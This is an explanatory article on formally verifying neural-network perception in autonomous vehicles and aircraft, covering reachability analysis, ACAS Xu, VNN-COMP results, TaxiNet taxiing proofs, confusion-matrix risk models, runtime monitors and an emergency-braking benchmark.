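# Formal verification of learned perception in autonomous systems, and the problem of joining perception and planning safety arguments

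## How controllers are verified, and why cameras make it harder

Autonomous cars, drones and aircraft use software to work out from sensor data where they are and what surrounds them, and then to choose how to move. Increasingly, a neural network does the first step. This network, called the perception component, turns camera images or LiDAR scans (distance measurements from laser pulses) into a state estimate, a short list of numbers such as the distance to the car ahead. Planning and control software then acts on those numbers.

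Formal verification is mathematical proof that a property holds for every input or behaviour in a stated set, whereas testing can only sample that set. Over the past two decades researchers have proved safety properties of adaptive cruise control, train control, quadcopters and aircraft collision avoidance. Nearly all of these proofs take the positions and speeds of the relevant objects as given. In an autonomous vehicle, the perception component estimates those quantities, and the evidence about that component is usually a score on a set of test images, which doesn't measure how perception errors affect the vehicle's behaviour. Combining this evidence with proofs about planning into one argument that the vehicle is safe is an unsolved problem.

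### The loop

Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, a survey of the field, describe a vision-based system as four components in a cycle. Four equations capture it:

- o = g(s, e). The sensor turns the true state s of the vehicle and its surroundings, under environmental conditions e such as light and weather, into an observation o, for instance an image.
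- ŝ = h(o). The perception component turns the observation into a state estimate ŝ.
- u = π(ŝ). The controller picks a command u, such as a steering angle or a braking force.
- s′ = f(s, u). The physics of the vehicle carries it from state s to the next state s′.

The new state s′ then goes back into g, forming a closed loop that repeats many times a second. An error in ŝ changes the command, which changes the vehicle's position and so the next image. A lane-keeping network with a slight bias to the left can therefore steer the car to where the road looks unlike anything in the training data, and the bias may grow there.

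Safety is a property of s. "The car stays in its lane" restricts where the car really is, whatever the value of ŝ. One way to prove such a property is to compute the reachable set, which is all states the system can reach from given starting states, and check that it contains no collision. Exact reachable sets are rarely computable, so tools compute a sound over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain every state that can occur and possibly some that cannot. If this larger set contains no collision, the system is collision-free, but otherwise the check is inconclusive, because the collision may be among the states that cannot occur. Another way is to find an invariant set, which the system never leaves once inside, and check that it contains all the starting states and no collision.

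### A proof with no camera in it

A car approaching a stop sign shows how this works when the state is known. The example comes from Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*. The car is at position x with speed v, and the sign is at position m. The car can brake at rate b or accelerate at rate A, and it makes a new choice at least every ε seconds. Stopping takes v²/2b metres, so the car can still stop in time as long as

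v² ≤ 2b(m − x).

Braking preserves this inequality, since both sides shrink at the same rate. Accelerating may break it. The controller may therefore accelerate only if the inequality would still hold after ε seconds at full acceleration, which works out as

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).

For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop. If it can accelerate at 2 m/s² and makes a new choice every tenth of a second, the rule lets it accelerate only if at least 11.4 metres remain. The states that satisfy the first inequality form an invariant set, and a theorem prover can check the argument for all speeds, distances and lengths of time.

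Fulton and colleagues list what such proofs assume. The designer must know what every agent on the road might do, and must have equations of motion accurate enough to predict the effect. The proof also takes the safety-relevant quantities, here x, v and m, as given, at best with a bounded error. Cameras undermine this last assumption because the software in a real car isn't given m and has to find the sign in an image. If the perception component places the sign two metres too far away, the controller applies its rule correctly to the wrong m, and the car can stop two metres past the line even though every step of the proof is correct.

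### When the controller is itself a network

Controllers π that were neural networks were also hard to verify. A network consists of layers of nodes. Each node computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and applies an activation function, most often ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU node therefore has two modes, and a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations of modes to examine. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network is unlikely.

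Tools get around this in practice with bound propagation, which pushes a range of inputs through the layers to get a range that the output cannot leave. A network with two ReLU nodes is enough to show the method and its weakness:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

Each node gives a value in [0, 1], so adding the ranges puts y in [0, 2]. This range is sound but too wide, because y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for the fact that the two nodes cannot both be positive for the same x. Splitting the input range at 0 fixes this. For x in [0, 1], the second node is always 0 and y lies in [0, 1]; for x in [−1, 0], the first node is always 0 and y also lies in [0, 1]. Together the halves give the true range. A verifier that had to prove y ≤ 1.5 would fail on the whole interval but succeed after one split.

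Branch and bound splits a problem wherever the bounds are too loose and drops each piece as soon as its bounds settle it. The number of pieces can grow very quickly, so tight bounds matter a great deal. The leading tools propagate linear bounds through the network instead of plain ranges. On the interval from −1 to 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These two bounds sum to exactly 1, so this method finds the right answer here without splitting.

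Reluplex instead extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, by letting a ReLU node temporarily hold an inconsistent value during the search. It splits on a node only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues tried it on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft whether and how to turn. The system's developers first stored precomputed advice for each situation in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was too large for certified avionics hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks that fit in under three megabytes. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers with 300 ReLU nodes in total.

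The inputs are the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading relative to the aircraft being controlled, and the speeds of both. The outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. All five inputs mean something to a pilot, so an engineer can write down what the network should do. Katz and colleagues formulated ten properties. One requires that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" in a stated range of situations with the intruder directly ahead. Another requires "strong right" when the intruder is near and approaching from the left.

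Reluplex proved both of these, the first on 42 networks and the second on the only network it applied to. One network should have either repeated "weak left" or reported no conflict when its previous advisory was "weak left" and vertical separation was large. Reluplex found an input where it did neither, which confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations. A property about distant, slow intruders failed on 35 networks, but the engineers reviewed the counterexamples and judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. Reluplex ran out of time on one property, about strong turns at large vertical separation.

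The proofs are a real success, but they cover only π. They assume the five numbers are correct, and they do not show that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision. Proving that would also require f, and Katz and colleagues left that proof to future work. They also used ordinary floating-point arithmetic with checks on the rounding error, which by their own account does not guarantee soundness.

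### What a camera changes

If the network takes the place of h and its input is an image, a property in the same style might require that, whenever a pedestrian stands within 20 metres, the estimated distance is off by at most one metre. A network verifier needs that condition written as a constraint on the input, which is a grid of pixel values. Somebody would have to supply a formula that holds for exactly those grids that show a pedestrian within 20 metres, and such a formula would make the network largely unnecessary. Mitra and colleagues make the same point about lane markings, which nobody can realistically define by pixel colours. A requirement that ŝ be close to s is called a perception contract. It is easy to state, but it refers to the true state, which appears nowhere in the network. ACAS Xu also had a table of approved answers to compare with, whereas no such table exists for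 images.

The sensor function g links the state s to the pixels. With an exact formula for g, a verifier could analyse h(g(s, e)) as one function of the state, and the specification problem would go away. But that formula would have to describe the shape and surface of every object in view, the light that falls on them, the lens and the electronics behind it. Proofs about cameras therefore replace g with a perception surrogate, a mathematical model of the camera and the scene, and the resulting theorem is about the surrogate. The surrogate may be plain geometry for a simple scene, or a second neural network that generates images.

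Size is also an obstacle. According to Fulton and colleagues, the usual model of a car or quadcopter has 10 to 15 differential equations. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters (the weights that training adjusts). A network that takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and perception networks can have billions of parameters.

Every unknown in the stop-sign proof had a range, but nobody has a range for e, which includes the weather, dirt on a lens, roadworks, and whatever vehicles may be towing next year. Letting e take any value does not help, because no camera can see through thick fog, so the proof would fail for every network. Designers instead restrict the claim to an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and rely on data from those conditions. The remaining danger is distribution shift, a difference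 between the conditions in which the data were collected and those met in use.

### Robustness to small pixel changes

Most work on verifying vision networks therefore checks local robustness, a property that can be stated without defining a pedestrian. A network is locally robust at an image o, with radius δ, if it gives the same answer for every image o′ in which each pixel value is within δ of its value in o. Because this is a precise statement about inputs and outputs, a verifier can prove it or find a counterexample. The property is useful because networks sometimes change their answer after alterations that no human would notice.

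Robustness does not guarantee safe driving, because it only requires that the network's answer stay the same within a given radius of the original image. A network that reports "road clear" for every image is perfectly robust at every radius. In practice, verifiers rule out this case by starting from images with a known correct label. But the proof then covers only the neighbourhoods of those images, not the new images a car would see on another street.

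The neighbourhoods are also tiny compared with what happens on a road. One set of problems, MetaRoom, tests how far a camera can move before an object classifier changes its answer, which is closer to driving than arbitrary pixel noise. It covers movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, or rotations of 0.00025 degrees. A car travelling at 10 metres per second moves about 33 centimetres between frames of a 30-frame-per-second video.

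Finally, robustness is assessed one image at a time, with all errors counted equally. In a control loop, the effect of an error depends on its type and how long it lasts. Losing sight of a parked car for one frame may be harmless, while an offset of 30 centimetres in every frame can take the vehicle out of its lane even if no single output looks unstable. Fulton and colleagues argue that most of the important properties of a vision system extend over time (for example, that an object does not vanish because something passes in front of it), and that verification methods for image networks ignore time altogether.

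### How large a vision network tools can verify

The annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, gives the best public measure of what the tools can do. The organisers run all entrants on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit; a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of the latest round. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation by straight lines with branch and bound on graphics processors. Its results on six groups of problems show the range:

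| Problems | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| MetaRoom | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

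The ACAS Xu problems, some of which once took days, are now routine. Three tools settled all 186 of them within a limit of 116 seconds each. Verification also now extends to networks as large as VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network. One tool proved all 18 of the VGG-16 properties, which range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values.

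It needs reading with care. The competition report does not give the size of the pixel changes for VGG-16, and the difficulty of a proof depends on that size at least as much as on the network. An ACAS Xu property covers a whole region of the sky, while an image property covers the immediate surroundings of one photograph. The type of network matters as well. The vision transformers in the table have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and more than a third of their problems stayed undecided at a change of 1/255 of the brightness range. (A tool called ACT reported all 200 as proved. The designers had removed nearly all problems with counterexamples from this group, so it cannot expose a verifier that says "proved" too readily, and ACT incurred ten penalties elsewhere.)

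The traffic-sign row is sobering for driving. These are compact networks whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1, and the best of them classifies over 96 per cent of German test signs correctly. Yet no tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. Results were better for object detection, which a car needs more than classification, but the test used a cut-down version of the YOLO detector and images of only 52 by 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties, each of which states that at least one bounding box still finds the object after a small perturbation.

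Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Some of the competition's hardest problems involve networks trained this way for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For pixel changes of up to 2/255, one such network classifies 83.5 per cent of test images correctly and has a robustness proof for 66 per cent. For changes of up to 8/255, only about 3 per cent of the brightness range, the figures are 57 and 35 per cent. The vision transformers classify about 60 per cent of their images correctly, so even with a full set of proofs they would misclassify about four in ten.

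The verifiers are also programs and can be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, received 94 penalties for incorrect results or missing counterexamples, and even the winner received one. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding agent. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for every tool to output a proof that others can check.

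Researchers have made more progress on network size than on the other three obstacles. Faster verifiers can check harder properties of h, and they can handle networks ten thousand times larger than before. This progress has not brought the specification, the sensor model or the limits on the environment any closer.

### Safety cases and assume-guarantee reasoning

Developers usually support claims about a whole vehicle with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Several safety standards call for one. The argument doesn't have to rest on a single theorem. It can combine proofs, simulations, road tests and records of how the developers worked, provided that it explains how each piece of evidence supports the claim above it. For a vehicle with learned perception, the weak spot is the step from "the network detects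 99 per cent of pedestrians in the test set" to "the car does not hit pedestrians".

Assume-guarantee reasoning is the most systematic way to build that step. Engineers prove each part of the system safe under stated assumptions about the other parts, then show that the other parts meet those assumptions. In the stop sign example, the assumption could be that the perception component never places the sign more than r metres beyond its true position. The controller then aims for a point r metres short of the estimate. That point is never beyond the sign, so the earlier proof applies again and the car stops in time, even if the estimate jumps about from one image to the next. However, the car often stops early, and absurdly early if r is large.

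The controller needed only one subtraction, but its safety now depends on the assumption that h(g(s, e)) never overshoots by more than r for any state and any conditions in the operational design domain. All four obstacles apply to verifying this assumption, although there is now a numerical target based on what the vehicle needs. Mitra and colleagues divide the task into correctness (the system is safe if perception keeps within the limit) and conformance (perception does keep within it). Decades of work on control systems help with correctness. Conformance mostly has to be established from data, which supports a claim about how often perception keeps within the limit, or about the conditions sampled, rather than a guarantee that it always does.

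A proof establishes a guarantee about a model. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) define assumptions as the conditions that must hold in the real system and its environment for that guarantee to carry over. They collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time monitoring published between 2014 and 2024. Assumptions about the mathematical model were the most common. Those about sensing and perception were often too vague to test, and authors rarely stated their assumptions about neural networks.

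## Aircraft taxiing from a wing camera

Keeping an aircraft near the centre line of a runway is among the simplest vision tasks. Nothing else moves, the speed is constant, and two numbers describe the aircraft's true state. Boeing built an experimental system for this task around a network called TaxiNet, and since 2021 several groups have used it to try out proofs about control loops that include a camera.

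TaxiNet uses an image from a camera on the aircraft to estimate two quantities. The cross-track error p is the sideways distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error θ is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the line. The property to prove is that the aircraft stays on the runway, which means that |p| never exceeds 10 metres in one version of the problem and 8 metres in another.

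In the 10-metre version, the aircraft moves according to two equations, applied every Δt = 0.05 seconds:

- p′ = p + vΔt sin θ
- θ′ = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

Here v is the speed (5 metres per second), L is the distance between the front and back wheels (5 metres), and φ is the steering angle. Once a second the controller takes a new pair of estimates and sets φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂, with the angles in degrees.

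Suppose the aircraft is 5 metres right of the line and pointing parallel to it. With correct estimates, the steering angle is −3.7 degrees, and the aircraft turns back towards the line at about 3.7 degrees per second. If the network reports 0 metres, the wheel stays straight and the aircraft continues parallel to the line. That single error does no harm, but a run of errors might, as might one error when the aircraft is already pointing at the edge. A proof therefore has to cover the loop over many images.

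### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) gave the first of these proofs in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. They had no formula for g, the map from states to images, so they trained a network to serve as one. (The Katz of Reluplex is Guy Katz, a different researcher.)

Sydney Katz and colleagues started with images from X-Plane, a flight simulator that supplies the true position and heading for each image. They shrank every image from 200 by 360 colour pixels to 8 by 16 grey ones, and used a small version of TaxiNet that takes images of that size. They then trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on the small images. A GAN consists of a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. Training against the discriminator makes the generator's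 images more realistic. Here the generator takes the state (p, θ) and produces the view from there. It also takes two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8, called latent variables, which account for differences between images taken in the same state, for example at different points along the runway. To make the proof manageable, the researchers then trained a simpler network, less than a tenth of the size, to imitate the generator.

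Next they fed the generator's output into the perception network. The combined network has four inputs, the state and the latent variables, and the pixels become an intermediate layer that nobody has to specify. Whether the estimate is right for every image the generator can produce from a given state is now an ordinary property of this network, which has one input fewer than ACAS Xu. The combined network is still used as a test problem in the 2026 verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe.

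The closed-loop proof divides the states, from −11 to 11 metres and from −30 to 30 degrees, into a grid of 128 by 128 cells, each about 17 centimetres wide and half a degree tall. For each cell, a network verifier bounds the steering angle over every state in the cell and every value of the latent variables. The equations of motion turn those bounds into a box of possible next states, and every cell the box touches counts as reachable. Repeating this step gives a sound over-approximation of the reachable set. Working backwards from the cells beyond the runway's edge gives every cell from which the aircraft might leave the runway, and the proof covers the remaining cells.

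Sydney Katz and colleagues proved in this way that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre. They map the safe starting states as coloured cells but don't report what percentage of all starting states are safe. Some starting states cannot be safe, because an aircraft at the 10-metre edge, pointing 10 degrees outwards, is leaving the runway at 0.87 metres per second before any correction can take effect.

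Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) reran the original method in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. They started from every state within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centre line, which is about 30 per cent of the grid. The computed reachable set shrank over time and after 22 seconds settled into an invariant set of 661 cells, or 4.0 per cent of the grid. They found that well over half of those cells were slack from over-approximation.

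Some of the slack comes from treating the state and the steering as unrelated. In a cell with headings from 0 to 0.5 degrees, for example, the controller's correction over the next second might grow from −0.8 degrees at the lowest heading to −1.0 at the highest. The new heading then lies between −0.8 and −0.5. The original method combines the lowest heading with the strongest correction and the highest heading with the weakest, and gets a range from −1.0 to −0.3, more than twice as wide. The rest of the slack comes from rounding up to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues avoided the first problem by analysing the networks and the equations of motion together, with a tool that tracks which output belongs to which input. They reduced the rounding error by joining two steps of the loop into one larger network and rounding only at the end.

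The invariant set fell to 383 cells with the first change and to 240 cells, or 1.5 per cent of the grid, with both. The original set was 175 per cent larger than the 240-cell set. But computing time rose from 51 machine-hours for the one-step version to 3,955 for the two-step version.

Tighter sets can make a proof possible where looser ones fail. When Cai and colleagues doubled the height and width of the cells to save time, only the two-step version could still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. With a less thoroughly trained controller, the original method could no longer prove this at 15 seconds, while both new versions still could. In both cases the modelled aircraft was safe, but the original method was too coarse to prove it.

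The theorem applies to real flights only if the generator can produce every image that the camera can deliver. The generator may also produce impossible images, which only make the proof harder, but the proof doesn't cover any real image it misses. Sydney Katz and colleagues therefore report a recall score, which measures how much of the range of plausible images the generator captures. If 950 out of 1,000 real images have a close match among the images the generator can make, recall is 95 per cent.

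Recall is the right thing to measure, but even a high score has limits. The images without a match may be the very ones the perception network gets wrong. Even a close match differs from the real image, so a local robustness proof would have to cover the distance between them for each pair. The "real" images here also came from a simulator, X-Plane, so the score doesn't account for any dirt, glare or worn paint that X-Plane doesn't render.

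Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, compared the generator's images with 1,002 simulator frames. The typical pixel error was about 4 per cent of the brightness range, even though the generator had been trained on those frames. Their own surrogate, a world model with about as many parameters, reduced the error to 3.2 per cent. They set the latent variables to the middle of their range, so the comparison measures the quality of a typical image and not how much variety the generator can produce. They also point out that the latent variables have no direct physical meaning. Nobody can therefore say which conditions a proof for all values between −0.8 and 0.8 covers. They write that no formal guarantee connects their own surrogate to the camera it replaces.

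### Turning test results into a probability

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) worked with Boeing on the full network, which has 24 layers and reads colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. They started from the confusion matrix, a table developers already produce that counts how often the network gives each answer for each true state, and did not try to model images.

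That requires a finite list of answers. They divided the sideways position into five zones (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and the heading into straight, left and right. Boeing supplied 11,108 images with known states. For heading, the counts came out like this:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
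| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The network classifies the heading correctly in 70 per cent of the images and the position in 62 per cent. It performs worst where mistakes matter most, placing 38 per cent of the 398 images taken from the far left in the centre and only 25 per cent correctly. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the training images mostly showed aircraft following the centre line, and that the camera's position may explain why left headings are easier than right ones. Their statement that the network avoids blatant errors, such as mistaking the left side for the right, is true of the two outer zones, but their counts include eight images from the inner zones with this mistake.

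The percentages in each row become the probabilities of a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. At each step, the model draws an estimate at random using the probabilities in the row for the true state, the controller picks a command for that estimate, and the aircraft moves. A few dozen numbers replace the camera, the weather and the network's millions of operations in this model.

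A chain with three states shows the calculation. An aircraft starts at the centre. With probability 0.05 a wrong estimate sends it to the edge, and otherwise it stays where it is. At the edge, a second wrong estimate takes it off the runway with probability 0.10, while a right one brings it back to the centre. The only way to leave within two steps is to make both errors in a row:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent.

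Within three steps, the aircraft can also stay at the centre once and then make both errors, which adds 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00475. The total is 0.975 per cent. The risk grows by nearly half a percentage point per step at first and reaches about 38 per cent after 100 steps.

The TaxiNet chain works the same way with more states. The aircraft starts at the centre, pointing straight. With probability 0.27 it turns right at the first step, usually because the network wrongly reports that it is pointing left. The aircraft is then right of centre and pointing right, and needs to turn back. With probability 0.20 the estimates lead the controller to go straight on instead, into the far right zone. There, the same mistake has probability 0.17 and takes the aircraft off the taxiway. The product of these three probabilities is about 0.9 per cent, and the corresponding path on the left adds almost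 nothing, so the published numbers imply roughly that risk of leaving the taxiway within three steering decisions. This figure does not apply to a real aircraft, because a single turn in this model moves the aircraft a whole zone sideways. PRISM, a standard tool for such chains, adds up all the paths over 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a run-time guard, a quick check on each image before the controller uses the estimate. They took a separate set of 5,554 images and looked for patterns in the network's internal values that accompanied errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One such pattern, which combines eight conditions on individual nodes, matched 755 images, and the network was wrong about all of them. In operation, the system rejects any image that matches a pattern and takes another. After ten rejections in a row it aborts, for instance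 by handing control to the pilot.

The guard passed 82.1 per cent of the 11,108 images. Accuracy on those images rose to 76 per cent for heading and 66 per cent for position. These gains are modest, but they compound because the aircraft leaves the taxiway only after several mistakes in a row. The same three-decision calculation with the new percentages gives a risk of about 0.4 per cent, less than half the earlier figure.

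Percentages estimated from a finite set of images are uncertain. None of the 398 far-left images was reported as "right", but with a sample that small the true rate could still be as high as 0.75 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). The group therefore used a tool called FACT to compute confidence intervals for the final risk from the raw counts. With a limit of two hours, they could not go beyond a horizon of 4, compared with 30 when computing the risk alone, and even then they had to leave out every transition that never occurred in the data. In the one case they could check, this omission changed the interval very little.

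The intervals account for sampling error but not distribution shift. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that the analysis assumes the test images are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the same one the aircraft will meet in use. In a talk on this work, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu answers the objection about unrepresentative data by calling this an average-case analysis, since a system ought to be safe at least in the average case. That is a reasonable defence of using the method to find unsafe systems, but a weak basis for accepting a system as safe, because accidents tend to happen in unusual conditions.

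The chain also draws each estimate independently, so a shadow that causes an error in one image has no effect on the next. The guard's figures depend heavily on this assumption. If each image independently fails the check with probability 0.179, the chance of ten failures in a row is about 3 in 100 million, but low sun in the lens would affect all ten images. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses part of the problem by splitting Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and building a separate chain for each. The paper explains that using a single pooled matrix amounts to assuming that the lighting is redrawn at every step.

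### Working out what perception must get right

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), by Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues from the same group, analyzes the system without any evidence about the network. It keeps the controller and the aircraft's motion but lets perception return any estimate at any time. Because arbitrary estimates can lead the aircraft off the taxiway, the group looks for the weakest condition on the estimates that keeps it safe, meaning that a perception component satisfies the condition if and only if the whole system is safe with it.

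The method is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning in which a program writes the assumption. It needs a finite model, so they used three sideways zones, each a little over 5 metres wide, and three headings. "Straight" covers everything within about 11.7 degrees of the line. The steps are as follows:

1. Check the system with perfect estimates. It came out safe, so any remaining danger is due to perception.
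2. Allow every estimate in every state, and mark the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned more than 35 degrees.
3. Work backwards. If the aircraft's own motion leads from a state to a marked one, and no estimate can come in between to prevent it, mark that state too.
4. Forbid every estimate that leads to a marked state. The sequences of estimates that remain are the weakest assumption.

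The result can be read as a list of acceptable estimates for each true state. When the aircraft is in the right-hand zone and pointing right, only three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable: "centre, pointing right", "right, pointing straight" and "right, pointing right". Each makes the controller turn left. When the aircraft is in the same zone but pointing straight, six of the nine are acceptable, because going straight on is harmless. When it is at the centre and pointing straight, any estimate is acceptable for one step.

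The system is safe if the camera and network meet every requirement on the list. The list is a much better specification than "be accurate" because developers can see from it which errors matter and can test it on any image with a known state. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses the requirements to help define what the network has to do. Mitra and colleagues note the similarity to perception contracts.

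TaxiNet doesn't meet these requirements. Based on the error rates in the paper, its estimate for an aircraft in the right-hand zone and pointing right is acceptable about 74 per cent of the time. Proving the requirements for all images would have been infeasible anyway, for the reasons discussed in the last section. So the group turned the assumption into a safety monitor that checks the estimates during operation and stops the aircraft at the first forbidden one.

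The monitor can't use the list directly, because it doesn't know the true state. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore computed a second, stricter assumption that refers only to the sequence of estimates. It forbids every sequence that could occur on a path ending off the taxiway. Some systems have no such assumption, because no sequence of estimates is safe enough. For the taxiing system, the assumption has only seven states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and aircraft. With 101 sideways zones instead of three, it has 301 states and takes 82 seconds to compute on a laptop.

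The monitor receives only unreliable estimates, but it can guarantee properties of the true position because it can track that position from the controller's commands. The modelled aircraft starts from a known position, each estimate determines a command, and each command moves the aircraft in exactly one way. The monitor's seven states match the seven combinations of zone and heading that the aircraft can reach. It uses the estimates only to predict the controller's next command, so its tracking stays correct even when the estimates are wrong.

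This makes the guarantee independent of the network, the camera and the weather, and it takes little computation. But the guarantee depends on the model of motion being exact. If a crosswind pushes the real aircraft sideways, the monitor's estimate of the aircraft's position becomes wrong and stays wrong, because nothing corrects it.

The monitor also stops the aircraft often. The group used the confusion-matrix chain to estimate how often, and found that the chance of a stop tends to 1 as the run gets longer, more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. The error rates printed in the paper imply a nearly 8 per cent chance of a stop by the second estimate. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop safely, but one about to land cannot.

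### Comparing the guarantees

The results don't add up to one argument, because they concern different networks, different limits and different models of motion. Side by side they look like this:

| Method | What it assumes | What it concludes | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator (Sydney Katz and colleagues, Cai and colleagues) | The generator can make every image the camera can deliver; the equations of motion are exact | From the verified starting states, the aircraft stays on the runway; from a wide range of starts, it settles near the centre | A real image unlike any the generator makes; wind or wheel slip |
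| Confusion matrix (Păsăreanu and colleagues) | Test images are independent samples of the conditions in use; the aircraft starts at the centre and moves between a few zones | A probability of leaving the taxiway within a set number of steps, with confidence intervals for short runs | New light or weather; errors that persist from one image to the next; motion the zones don't capture |
| Weakest assumption with a monitor (Păsăreanu and colleagues) | Nothing about images or the network; a known start, exact motion and a safe way to stop | The aircraft never leaves the taxiway, though it may stop often | Drift that the model of motion leaves out; a stop that comes too late |

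To test all three methods, suppose a fault makes TaxiNet report "centre, pointing straight" for every image. The generator-based proof would expose the fault, because it includes starting states where the aircraft points a few degrees off the line, and from those states the aircraft would roll straight off the runway. The Markov chain would give a risk of zero, because its aircraft starts at the centre, pointing straight, and never drifts as the controller steers it straight ahead. The monitor would keep accepting the report for the same reason. On a real taxiway, slightly uneven tyres would be enough to take the aircraft over the edge without triggering an alarm.

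## Emergency braking from a front camera

Stopping a car for a stationary vehicle ahead is a harder version of the taxiing problem. Cai and colleagues introduced it as a benchmark alongside their taxiing work. The images imitate those from a camera in the driving simulator CARLA and have 32 by 32 pixels, eight times as many as in the taxiing proofs. The state is again two numbers, the distance d to the obstacle, up to 60 metres, and the car's speed v, up to 30 metres per second.

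A network known as the perception head estimates d from the image. A second network takes this estimate and the true speed, and chooses a braking command u between 0 and 1. Twenty times a second, the state changes as follows:

- d′ = d − 0.05v
- v′ = v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u)

The car therefore slows at 7.93 m/s² under full braking and at 2.53 m/s² with the brakes off, which is far faster than a real car slows when coasting. It has to stop before its distance to the obstacle reaches zero.

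The starting states form a grid of 100 by 100 cells, each spanning 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed. A cell is verified if the car provably stops in time from every state in it, for every image that the perception surrogate can produce. It is falsified if a simulation from at least one state in it ends in a collision. Otherwise it is unresolved.

### Cells that need no camera

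For most of these cells, simple mechanics determines whether the car hits the obstacle, regardless of the network's output. By the stopping-distance formula from the stop-sign example, a car travelling at 15 m/s needs about 14 metres to stop under full braking and about 44 metres with the brakes off. It therefore always stops in time if the obstacle is more than 45 metres away and always hits it if the obstacle is less than 14 metres away, so the image affects the outcome only at distances in between.

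The equations of motion imply that about 3,775 of the grid's 10,000 cells are safe even if the controller never brakes. About 3,300 others contain a state from which even full braking comes too late. In the remaining 2,900 or so, the outcome depends on what the network reads from the image, so a proof about perception is tested mainly on these cells.

### Unrolling the loop

Cai and colleagues first ran 5,000 simulations from each cell and found collisions from 3,463 cells. They then tried to prove the remaining cells safe, using an image generator (a GAN, as in the taxiing work) in place of the camera. When they analysed one step of the loop at a time, they could not prove any cell safe, even those where the car is almost 60 metres away and barely moving.

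The cause is the rounding to whole cells. The lightest braking reduces speed by 0.13 m/s per step, less than half the height of a cell. The range of possible speeds still overlaps the cell it started in, so the method has to count that whole cell as reachable again. Rounding can also exaggerate forward movement, because any movement can extend the range of distances into the next cell. In the analysis, a car can therefore creep to the obstacle without ever slowing down.

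Cai and colleagues reduced this error by unrolling, joining several steps into one network and rounding only at the end, as they had for taxiing. Over three steps, even the lightest braking cuts the speed by 0.38 m/s, which is more than a cell's height, so the speed must fall by at least one cell. The number of verified cells rose from 0 with one step to 384 with two and 2,669 with three. Beyond three steps the composed network became too large to analyse in practice, and 3,868 cells (38.7 per cent) stayed unresolved.

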